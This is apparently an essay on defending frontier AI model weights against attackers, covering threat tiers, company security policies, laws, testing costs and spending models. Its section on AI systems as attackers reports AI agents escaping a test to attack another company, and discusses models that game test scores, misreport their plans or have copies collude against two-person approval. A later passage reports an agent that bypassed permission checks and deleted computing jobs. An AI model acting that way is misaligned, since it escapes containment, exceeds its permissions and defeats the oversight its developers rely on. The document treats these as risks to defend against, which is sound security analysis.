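Restrictions on stronger models are less useful once a weaker model is good enough. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX most often chose Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash models, because they were capable, cheap and showed no observable safeguards when users described the work as security testing (Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026)). When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it,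 and the developer can't close the attacker's account.

If open-weight models are seven months behind and the length of cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months, the best open model can handle tasks about 36 percent as long as the frontier model can:

1 ÷ 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 0.36

With an eight-month doubling time, the figure is 55 percent. The gap may be different for hacking, and distillation could narrow it.

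The lag delays weaker attackers' next improvement but doesn't take away the tools they already have. Some also get around restrictions with stolen accounts. Amazon observed a campaign in which attackers used stolen access keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Developers can cancel stolen keys, so this is an unreliable way to run a long operation.

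States have more options. They can run open models on their own computers, where no foreign company can monitor their use, or try to steal the weights of a restricted model. The better a restricted model is at hacking, the more a state gains by stealing it. Restricting access protects the public from misuse, but it also gives strong attackers another reason to target the developer.

The seven-month lag is long enough for a careful company to fix many of the flaws that a restricted model finds, but a company that takes a year to install updates gets almost no benefit from it.

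### AI systems as attackers

In all the field cases above, a person chose the target. Google's researchers said in 2026 that they had no evidence of fully autonomous hacking, according to iTnews. But an AI system could attack without anyone intending it to. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes AI systems as a class of adversary.

Attacks by AI systems that escape containment are no longer only theoretical. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that should have kept them isolated. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) counts seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, but that total also includes AI systems that people used in attacks. Only systems that escaped containment belong in this class of adversary.

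RAND's tiers are a poor fit for an AI system that is itself the attacker. It has no staff or budget of its own, only the computing power and accounts it can reach. Many copies can work at once, which might let it do as much work as a large team. It may also start inside the developer's network with permission to edit code or manage servers, so it could resemble an OC3 insider, but without the bribe or grievance that can motivate a human one.

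An AI system's intent is also difficult to judge. It could break into a server to get a better test score without intending harm, and its answers about its plans may be unreliable. Developers therefore have to consider what the system could do with its access, even when they have no reason to think it is hostile. Some ordinary protections against insiders may also fail. Requiring two approvals to copy the weights is much less useful if both come from copies of the same model, because whatever misleads one copy may mislead the other.

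## Which attackers must AI developers defend against?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves which attackers to defend against. The main European and American laws don't specify whether a company's security must stop a criminal gang, a dishonest researcher or a foreign intelligence service. Several companies name the attackers they intend to stop in voluntary policies, which they can rewrite. In the policies below, no company commits unconditionally to stopping a leading state that is determined to steal a model.

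### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

The most detailed list is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version of May 2025. It set out a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which applied once a model could do either of two things:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic

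Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under the standard, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Anthropic wanted to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded states that specifically target it, and about ten other groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days.

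ASL-3 also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who had access to the systems that process the weights, or could request it. This definition had little to do with skill, and one critic argued that it could cover hundreds of people, some outside the company. ASL-3 was therefore weaker than RAND's SL3 in one important way, since SL3 covers insiders and ASL-3 left out those who could most easily copy a model.

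The boundaries are hard to apply to real attacks. The SweetSpecter phishing campaign of 2024 targeted OpenAI specifically but used ordinary methods. If the same group had sent those emails to Anthropic, the attack would seem out of scope based on its targeting but in scope based on its methods.

Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that a stolen model would not make the excluded states and groups much more dangerous. For insiders, it argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It did not justify the exclusions by claiming that these attackers were too hard to stop.

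The argument about insiders doesn't account for the possibility that one of them puts the weights online, which would immediately give everyone a model without safeguards. The policy also left protection against state theft of more powerful models to a future standard, ASL-4, but Anthropic replaced the policy before publishing the details of that standard.

### What changed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections or equally strong ones. Its recommendations for the industry go much further. If AI could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". For AI that can automate AI research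 or dramatically speed it up, it recommends the same level of security, along with protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped its earlier commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing protections.

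Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations that involve a model capable of automating AI research:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures.** Anthropic will match or exceed them. This requires strong evidence about all of those competitors, so one secretive company could stop the promise from ever applying.

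SL4 may also be too weak for Anthropic's goal for automated AI research, which is to ensure that even groups backed by "top-tier states" don't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. RAND designed SL4 to defend against OC4 operations, but a top-tier state could mount an OC5 operation. Anthropic says the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers, which could raise it to SL5. Anthropic would exclude attackers bound by their own credible safety regime, so an international agreement could lower the requirement again.

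Timing is a more immediate problem. In its October 2026 safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says its AI might automate large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of its main programme of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic should try very hard to do at least what it says everyone should have to do, and doubts that the policy will make this happen.

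Anthropic has since slowed down, though no rule forced it to. On 30 November 2026 it postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, partly to better protect its weights (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This is good evidence that the company takes security seriously, but Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough.

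### What other developers promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases safeguards on how dangerous a model is. A model with "High" capabilities needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capabilities also needs them during development. The framework doesn't use RAND's tiers or a comparable list of attackers. A critical 2025 essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the framework's security appendix as mostly principles and themes, such as "Comprehensive Security Threat Models". The essay also criticizes OpenAI for not yet specifying how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

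That gap became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI then tightened its research systems and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) emphasises monitoring, alignment and containment. These measures mainly address what OpenAI's own models might do, although restricting network access also makes theft harder.

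Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. Members of the team that created the levels criticised the choice of SL2 in an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, because SL2 isn't designed to stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders.

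Microsoft, xAI and Meta published shorter statements in 2025. In the table, "voluntary" means that the policy itself creates no legal duty.

| Policy | Attackers included | Attackers excluded | Trigger | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2025) | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, basic insiders, untargeted state attacks | States that target Anthropic, about ten elite groups, insiders with access to weights | Help with weapons, or automating an entry-level researcher | Voluntary |
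| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | "Most attackers" in its own plans; top-tier states in its advice to the industry | Attackers bound by a credible safety regime, in the advice | New weapons, or automated AI research | Voluntary; the advice is not a promise |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | No tier | None named | High or Critical capabilities | Voluntary |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (2025) | Those that SL2, SL3 or SL4 should stop | Stronger attackers, by implication | Rises with the model's capabilities | Voluntary recommendation |
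| Microsoft (2025) | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | None named | High-risk capabilities | Voluntary |
| xAI (2025) | Motivated attackers without a state | States, by implication | None; applies generally | Voluntary |
| Meta (2025) | No tier | None named | High or critical risk | Voluntary, and limited to what is practicable |

These policies mostly stop at about OC3. Anthropic and Google DeepMind discuss defence against leading states, but only as a recommendation for more capable models.

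### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. They must consider the model's current and expected capabilities, but they choose how strong an attacker to plan for.

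A March 2025 draft of the code set a minimum of RAND's SL3. The final version has no numbered level. It also exempts a model if a more capable one is freely available for download. If open-weight models stay about seven months behind the frontier, the security commitment would lapse for most frontier models within about a year.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, but companies must follow what they publish or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, if it results in death or injury. A foreign state could therefore steal a model for its own research without triggering this reporting requirement.

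In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act that called for "reasonable" protections, including against "sophisticated actors". After negotiations with the governor, the state amended the act to be much closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 instead directs the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft, tampering and insiders, and to put them into contracts. These requirements could be the most specific of all, but they would apply only to companies that do business with the department.

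| Text | Standard | Names a tier? | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | "Adequate" protection | No | Yes |
| EU code of practice | A goal that names attackers, with "appropriate" measures | No; the company chooses | Once a company signs, as a way to comply with the Act |
| California, SB 53 | Disclosure of security practices | No | Yes, including what the company publishes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mostly disclosure | No | From 1 January 2027 |
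| US defence act for 2026 | Requirements for the Defense Department to write | No | Through contracts |

The American disclosure laws give companies a reason to be vague. A company that publishes a promise to stop OC4 operations could face a penalty if it fails to do so, while one that promises "layered controls" faces little risk of one.

This may help explain why companies write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is its framework under California's SB 53. It lists measures such as encryption, staff screening and approval by several people, but the only class of attacker in its list of security measures is "insider threats". It is also a public summary of OpenAI's framework for the EU code, so the full version may include attackers that the summary omits. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in a separate document. According to thezvi's *Anthropic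 Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised that document as weaker than Anthropic's voluntary policy.

The result is that the documents with legal force are often less specific about attackers than the documents without it.

### Can a company prove that it would stop a state?

A law that named a tier would let outsiders compare a company's defences with a known standard. But RAND (2024) said its own benchmarks "should not be seen as requirements or part of a compliance regime". One problem is that a company can prove it has installed a control much more easily than it can prove an attacker would fail.

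Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 percent confident that an operation would have less than a 20 percent chance of success. It hires teams to attack the company, and every attack fails. If the true chance of success were 20 percent, the probability that *n* independent attacks would all fail is 0.8ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at 14 attacks:

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

If each test used the full budget for its tier, this is what the tests would cost:

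| Tier | Budget for one operation | Cost of 14 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OC2 | $10,000 | $140,000 |
| OC3 | $1 million | $14 million |
| OC4 | $10 million | $140 million |
| OC5 | $1 billion | $14 billion |

A large developer could pay for the OC3 tests and perhaps the OC4 tests, although the OC4 tests would need 1,400 skilled people. Nobody could realistically run the OC5 tests. Even if someone did, the developer would fix flaws between attacks, so the first and last tests would be of different systems.

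Regulators can, however, give testers an employee's login and see whether they reach the weights, which skips the slow and expensive early stages of an outside attack. They can also inspect the design. I think these methods make a legal requirement reasonable up to about SL3. A certificate that a company could stop OC5 would mostly be opinion.

A government can require companies to defend against specified types of attacker, as the United States does with nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives operators a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers they must be able to stop. It keeps the details secret and tests the guards with mock assaults. Under a separate rule, operators don't have to design their plants to withstand attacks by a foreign enemy of the United States, so the government keeps responsibility for those.

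### Should companies or governments stop states?

The economic case for requiring more is that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that hides a weakness in a model to exploit in wartime. The weakness would not affect the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has too little reason to look for it.

The same is true of theft. Suppose a security programme costs $300 million and lowers the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. If the theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the programme is worth only $100 million to the developer. If it would cost society as a whole $10 billion, the programme is worth $1 billion to society. A developer that considers only its own losses won't pay for the programme, and one that does pay may fall behind competitors that don't. A rule that applies to every developer in a country would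 reduce that disadvantage, though not against developers in other countries.

The practical objection to the strictest version is that companies can't comply with it. IFP thinks no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority operation by a leading state. It proposes that the US government own such facilities and lead their construction, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. If Congress required SL5 today, regulators would have to choose between stopping frontier development and exempting everyone.

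Claims about what is impossible can become outdated, though. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

Governments can also do things that companies can't, such as gather intelligence on foreign hackers, threaten sanctions and retaliate. Some strategists would rely on deterrence between the great powers, so that security could concentrate on keeping weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This is risky because a government can't retaliate for a theft it doesn't know about, and the victim may never notice the theft. Developers may also hesitate to depend on a government that wants access to their models, as Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department showed.

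Governments can't make up for careless companies either. In three of the seven intrusions described earlier, the attackers got in by ordinary means, such as leaked passwords. Fixing such weaknesses won't stop an OC5 operation, but it may force a state to spend much more. The most convincing division is therefore for companies to defend against attacks up to OC3 and the cheaper methods that states use, while governments help pay for defences against full OC4 and OC5 operations.

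Anthropic now supports binding rules. Its proposed federal framework includes security requirements for weights and the authority to block risky models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November Amodei also called for mandatory security assessments before a company trains a new frontier model. Anthropic could gain from such rules if smaller competitors struggled to afford to comply, but this doesn't make the argument for them wrong.

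### Should the requirement rise with the model's abilities?

Most company policies already require more security for more dangerous models. This makes sense because guarding a weak model against a foreign intelligence service would be wasteful when anyone can download a better one. This approach also lets small developers avoid costs that only a frontier company could afford.

One weakness is that companies describe dangerous capabilities loosely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry group, finds that several companies' thresholds for hacking refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help for attackers. These words leave each developer to judge how much help is too much.

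The thresholds also focus on the wrong people for deciding how much security a model needs. The Forum notes that they mostly concern low-skilled attackers who might misuse a model, and generally don't discuss how highly skilled state groups might use it. A state's best hackers could find a model worth stealing even if it gives a novice little help, so a security threshold should also consider the model's value to attackers able to steal it.

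Timing is harder to fix. A company can discover a model's new ability in a few days of testing, but it may need years to build secure data centres and replace vulnerable software. If a rule applies only after a model passes the threshold, the weights will already be on the old systems. Amodei's proposal to assess security before training would prevent this, but the security would take just as long to build. A developer would therefore have to start building for the attackers it expects in two or three years, before it knows exactly what its models will be able to do.

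## How does a threat model become controls and spending?

A developer that has chosen which attackers to stop still has to decide what to build, in what order and at what cost. The work has six steps:

1. List the assets and every place where a copy exists.
2. Choose an attacker tier for each asset.
3. Trace the routes that such an attacker could take.
4. Assign controls to each route.
5. Hire people to attack the result.
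6. Revise the threat model after tests, incidents and major changes.

The most valuable asset of Marram, a hypothetical developer, is an unreleased two-terabyte model that speeds up Marram's research. Marram has planned for OC3 operations, but it now thinks states will want the model. It therefore raises its target to OC4, which means attacks by 100 people working for a year with $10 million.

### From assets to routes

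Marram's list shows twelve copies of the weights, but a search finds two more, one on a backup system and one on a forgotten test server. Forgotten copies are a common enough problem that Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to get past a company's main defences.

Marram can set different targets for different assets, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest. It chooses OC4 for the weights and OC3 for its training code. The keys that decrypt the weights need the same protection as the weights.

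Next, Marram traces the routes to the model weights. A hacker could take over a researcher's laptop, steal a login and work through the research network to a server that holds the weights. A planted engineer could start inside that network. A state could also tamper with a server before delivery. An OC3 gang could realistically try only the first route, while an OC4 operation could try all three.

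All three routes end with the thief reading a copy of the weights and getting it out. Controls at that point are especially valuable because they can also stop a thief who takes a route nobody at Marram thought of.

### Which controls serve both tiers?

These are illustrative choices for Marram:

| Area | Needed for OC3 | Extra work for OC4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to weights | Few copies, few people, two approvals for any copying | None |
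| Data leaving the weight servers | A limit set in software | A physical limit that a hacker can't reprogram |
| Software on those servers | Approved programs only | Deeper checks for hidden flaws |
| Logs | Kept for a year | Kept for several years, out of an intruder's reach |
| Staff | Background checks, a way to report odd approaches | Interviews with people who know the applicant, repeated checks |
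| Network | Separate from the office network | No outside connection for unreleased models |
| Hardware | Known suppliers | Inspection for tampering, chips that protect the weights from the rest of the server |
| Buildings | Guards and locks | Rooms that block stray signals and eavesdropping |

Marram can keep most of its OC3 controls. Real policies also share controls across attacker tiers. In 2025 Anthropic listed two-party approval and limits on outgoing data among its measures against non-state attackers, and the draft SL5 standard requires both against the strongest states.

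A limit on outgoing data works against every tier because the time needed to copy the weights depends on their size, not the thief's skill. If Marram lets one gigabyte a day leave its weight servers, copying two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days. A thief might shrink the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, but would still need 500 days.

This is harder for a model with customers. Ten million answers a day at four kilobytes each come to 40 gigabytes. A limit that allowed this much traffic would also let a thief take the full two terabytes in 50 days.

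### Testing and revising

Marram could give hired attackers an ordinary researcher's login and ask them to steal a dummy file as large as the weights. This would be a reasonable test of its defenses against OC3 attackers. For stronger attackers, Nevo argues that commercial testers can't reproduce a state's methods. He wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to run quarterly exercises against strategically important AI systems, using zero-days, physical intrusion and insider logins.

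Incidents can expose gaps that a test missed. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, and nobody took any weights. After a case like this, Marram should add its vendors' systems to its list of routes.

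In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and old instructions led it to start other agents that skipped permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake but can't confirm it, because its monitoring didn't cover these agents. A threat model that lists only human insiders would not have covered this risk.

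A discovery elsewhere can also force a developer to revise its threat model. Daily Sabah reports that in December 2026 the NSA said unspecified findings by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although American officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. A state could record a developer's encrypted traffic now and read it later if the encryption is broken. Some of the stolen insights might still be current by then, even if the weights were out of date.

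### What should come first?

Marram's first job is to finish its OC3 work, because 500 employees can still reach the weights. Suppose each of them has a 0.1 percent chance a year of taking a bribe or losing control of a work account to an attacker. If these events are independent, the chance that an attacker gets enough people to copy the weights is:

| People with access | One person can copy the weights | Copying takes two people |
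| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 39% | 9% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |

The last figure is too optimistic, since an attacker who controls one employee's account can use it to trick a second employee. But the improvement is large and requires no new building. RAND thought in 2024 that developers could, within a year, keep weights on fewer systems, cut the number of people with access, hire outside testers and set up insider threat programmes. None of these measures was widespread at the time.

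Buildings, vetted staff and trusted hardware take years to put in place. If Marram starts on them only after finishing its quick measures, it will have no defence against some OC4 routes for most of that time. It should start designing the buildings and negotiating with chip makers now, while its security team reduces access.

The order also matters because a weak basic control can make an expensive one ineffective. A shielded room does little to protect the weights if a forgotten test server holds another copy.

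### The draft SL5 standard

The March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies this reasoning to the strongest attackers. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to make frontier AI systems able to withstand leading states' top-priority operations by 2028 or 2029. The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't ask them to work at that level today. The first draft therefore concentrates on the work they would have to start years ahead.

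Its main requirements are:

- **Network:** Research takes place on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated areas that each occupy a single site and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers go by encrypted drive.
- **Buildings:** The rooms follow American rules for handling secret intelligence, with no ordinary windows, no wireless devices and double doors that stop one person from following another in.
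- **Hardware:** AI chips must protect the model even if an attacker controls the server around them or tampers with the chip. The draft notes that commercial protections for AI chips don't cover physical attacks, and chip makers need years to add new features.
- **Staff:** Employees have one of five sensitivity levels. Only those at the highest level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and always with a second person.
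- **Outside data:** Training data and code wait in a separate area until the developer has checked them for hidden attacks. The drafters admit that no current method does this reliably against sophisticated attackers.

Vetting is the clearest case for government help. A company can interview an applicant's references, but it has no access to intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues say developers may need classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. They leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough. Nevo also wants government testbeds for AI hardware and small pilot data centres that run models but don't train them from scratch.

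The draft had input from OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though they may not endorse all of it. Its most serious problem may be timing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before SL5 exists. The institute runs the project, so it has a reason to stress urgency, but the earliest date in Anthropic's roadmap, early 2027, is also at least a year before the Task Force's target.

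### How much should a developer spend?

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend on security. It starts with the expected loss, which is the probability of a breach multiplied by the damage. They assumed that each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before. For two broad families of curves that fit this assumption, they showed that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e* (about 37 percent) of the expected loss.

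A simple case shows where the 37 percent comes from. Let *E* be the expected loss without the extra security, and suppose that spending *z* reduces it to *E*e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The company wants the lowest total of spending and remaining loss:

*z* + *E*e^(−*kz*)

The total is lowest when the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. This gives:

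*z* = ln(*kE*) / *k*

That is ln(*kE*) / *kE* of the expected loss, a share that peaks at 1/*e* when *kE* equals *e*. If *kE* is below 1, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, so the company should spend nothing.

Suppose Marram faces a 10 percent chance of a theft that would cost it $20 billion. Its expected loss is $2 billion, so it should spend at most $0.74 billion. If the same theft would cost society as a whole $100 billion, the expected social loss is $10 billion and the limit is $3.7 billion.

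These are upper limits, and the best amount may be much lower. It depends on how much it costs to halve the remaining risk:

| Cost of each halving | Best for Marram | Best for society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | $0.38 billion | $0.61 billion |
| $500 million | $0.74 billion | $1.90 billion |
| $1 billion | $0.47 billion | $2.79 billion |
| $2.5 billion | Nothing | $3.68 billion |

When security is cheap, Marram's own interest leads it to spend fairly close to what society would want. The gap is widest for expensive controls, which are mostly the ones needed against state attackers. At $2.5 billion per halving, a sensible company would spend nothing, while society would want it to spend almost $3.7 billion.

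This is a good argument for public rules or public money. A rule can require a developer to act on losses to other people, which today's laws mostly don't do. Public money makes more sense for work that many developers could use, such as research on tamper-resistant chips.

However, the model's assumptions often fail for AI developers. Security against states requires large investments that may be useless if only partly completed, such as an isolated data centre. A $1.2 billion facility that cut Marram's expected loss from $2 billion to $0.2 billion would be worth building, even though it would cost 60 percent of the original expected loss.

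Attackers react to controls, so a state that can't get the weights may spend more or go after the insights instead. The model also gives a small chance of ruin the same weight as a steady stream of minor losses with the same average, which makes it poorly suited to a theft that could bankrupt the company or help someone build a weapon.

The expected loss is also very uncertain, because estimates of what stolen weights are worth differ by a factor of about 150. The Gordon-Loeb result is more useful for showing why private and public budgets differ than for setting either one.

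### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions. The press accounts don't identify the assessors or the missing controls, so "just below" could mean one unfinished measure or several serious gaps.

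Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Her view supports the anonymous sources, although all three people may have relied on the same assessments. Newmoney's *Financial Times* stresses that the rating describes how well the companies could resist an attack, not whether anyone has stolen a model.

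Neither company stated its own level in its reply. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needs cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI said security was a priority and that it uses several layers of protection, some of which rely on AI, according to Newsit.

Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its August risk report, which covers events up to 15 July 2026. It said that its ASL-3 protections still don't cover sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. The gap on insiders alone could put the company just below SL3.

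The report lists ten security controls, among them two-party approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing data and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. According to rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten without saying which. The redactions may keep useful information from attackers, but they also prevent outsiders from judging how strong the controls are. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have asked for an external review but had not. Still, companies rarely exaggerate their own weaknesses, so the admission about states is fairly strong evidence.

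Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. Its success against distillation could also tempt rivals that can no longer copy a model through ordinary accounts to steal the weights instead.

### The cost to research speed

Rosen said stronger protection would mean isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow research. OpenAI has already tried some of this. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times report, describes an "information tenting" policy that required staff working on the o1 model to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. This makes insights harder to steal, but a researcher outside the project may waste weeks on an idea that someone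 inside it has already rejected.

The SL5 draft would change daily work more. It bans interactive coding inside the weight enclaves, so researchers would have to get every program tested and approved before running it there. It also warns that training one model across several distant sites might become impossible.

Lost research time can cost more than the controls themselves. If security measures wasted 5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending, the loss would be almost $1 billion a year, on top of the price of equipment and guards.

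A developer could also measure the cost in months of lead. If security slows research by 10 percent, the developer loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, the security preserves more lead than it costs only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 17 percentage points:

1.2 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.17

If the theft would shorten the lead by only four months, the figure rises to 30 points. Few controls could achieve that alone, so a developer has good reason to begin with measures that barely slow its researchers, such as deleting spare copies of the weights.

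## Is the threat, and China's part in it, exaggerated?

Security that slows research is justified only if the threat is serious. Few people in the debate deny that Chinese state hackers are active, but there is disagreement about how much those hackers have taken from AI companies, how much more they would try to take, and what the United States should do in response.

### The case that China is the main threat

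Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in June 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he warned that American developers were "basically just handing superintelligence to the CCP", meaning China's Communist Party. He thought that thousands of people, subject to almost no background checks, knew the companies' most important techniques, and that stealing those techniques would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He worried most that China would later steal a model that could do AI research by itself. China could then automate its own research immediately, and any American lead would vanish.

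He predicted that breakthroughs needed for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work) would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and the public record can't show whether he was right. He had expected American developers to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but Chinese models are only about seven months behind. The secrets may have leaked, or he may have overestimated the lead secrecy would give American companies. Distillation and China's own research could also explain the short gap.

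*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will spy on and sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects because a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival. In its view, one zero-day in an iPhone or Slack is enough to spy on most AI companies. But it expects the United States to do the same to China, so it supports the claim that states are a serious threat more than the claim that China in particular is.

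*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, focuses on China because it has the engineers, energy and chips to compete, though the report says other powers have probably penetrated American developers too. In 2026 Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that China "intends to achieve global dominance by 2030", according to Claims Journal. Rosen and Covino are more restrained in *After Mythos*, warning that most frontier companies are vulnerable to "highly capable state and criminal actors".

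China has many hackers, a record of stealing from technology companies, and AI developers who could use what it stole. These are reasons for concern even if no secret theft has happened yet. Russia and North Korea also have the hackers and the record, but they lack the computing power.

### The case for doubt

Political scientists define "threat inflation" as attempts by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) compared warnings about cyberattacks with the claims that preceded the Iraq War. In 2002 The New York Times, citing anonymous officials, wrongly reported that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme. Vice President Dick Cheney then cited the article on television as evidence, which made the claim seem independently supported even though it still came from the same officials.

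Brito and Watkins also criticised an influential think-tank commission for stressing that outsiders probed the Pentagon's computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. A probe is like trying a doorknob, so the number doesn't show how often anyone got in.

Similar repetition occurs in the AI debate. The investor Marc Andreessen called the AI companies' security "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and said it was his "own assumption" that China downloaded all their research every night. Aschenbrenner quoted him in 2024, and a 2025 War on the Rocks article made the same comparison. The repetition adds no evidence, although the article also cites specific weaknesses that Gladstone AI found.

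A reply by Princeton CITP, *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, rejected Brito and Watkins's conclusions. Later events partly support the reply. NotPetya showed that states could do great damage, and Volt Typhoon showed that they were preparing to. Brito and Watkins's demand for evidence that the public can check is still reasonable.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay raised similar doubts about China in *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (Belfer Center, 2015). He argued that Chinese agencies collected more data than they could absorb, that rival bureaucracies didn't share it well, and that China gained too much from trade to do serious harm. He also saw little skill or subtlety in its military hacking. Some of this is out of date, because Volt Typhoon's hackers stayed hidden for years and AI can now sort stolen files, as it did for GTG-1002.

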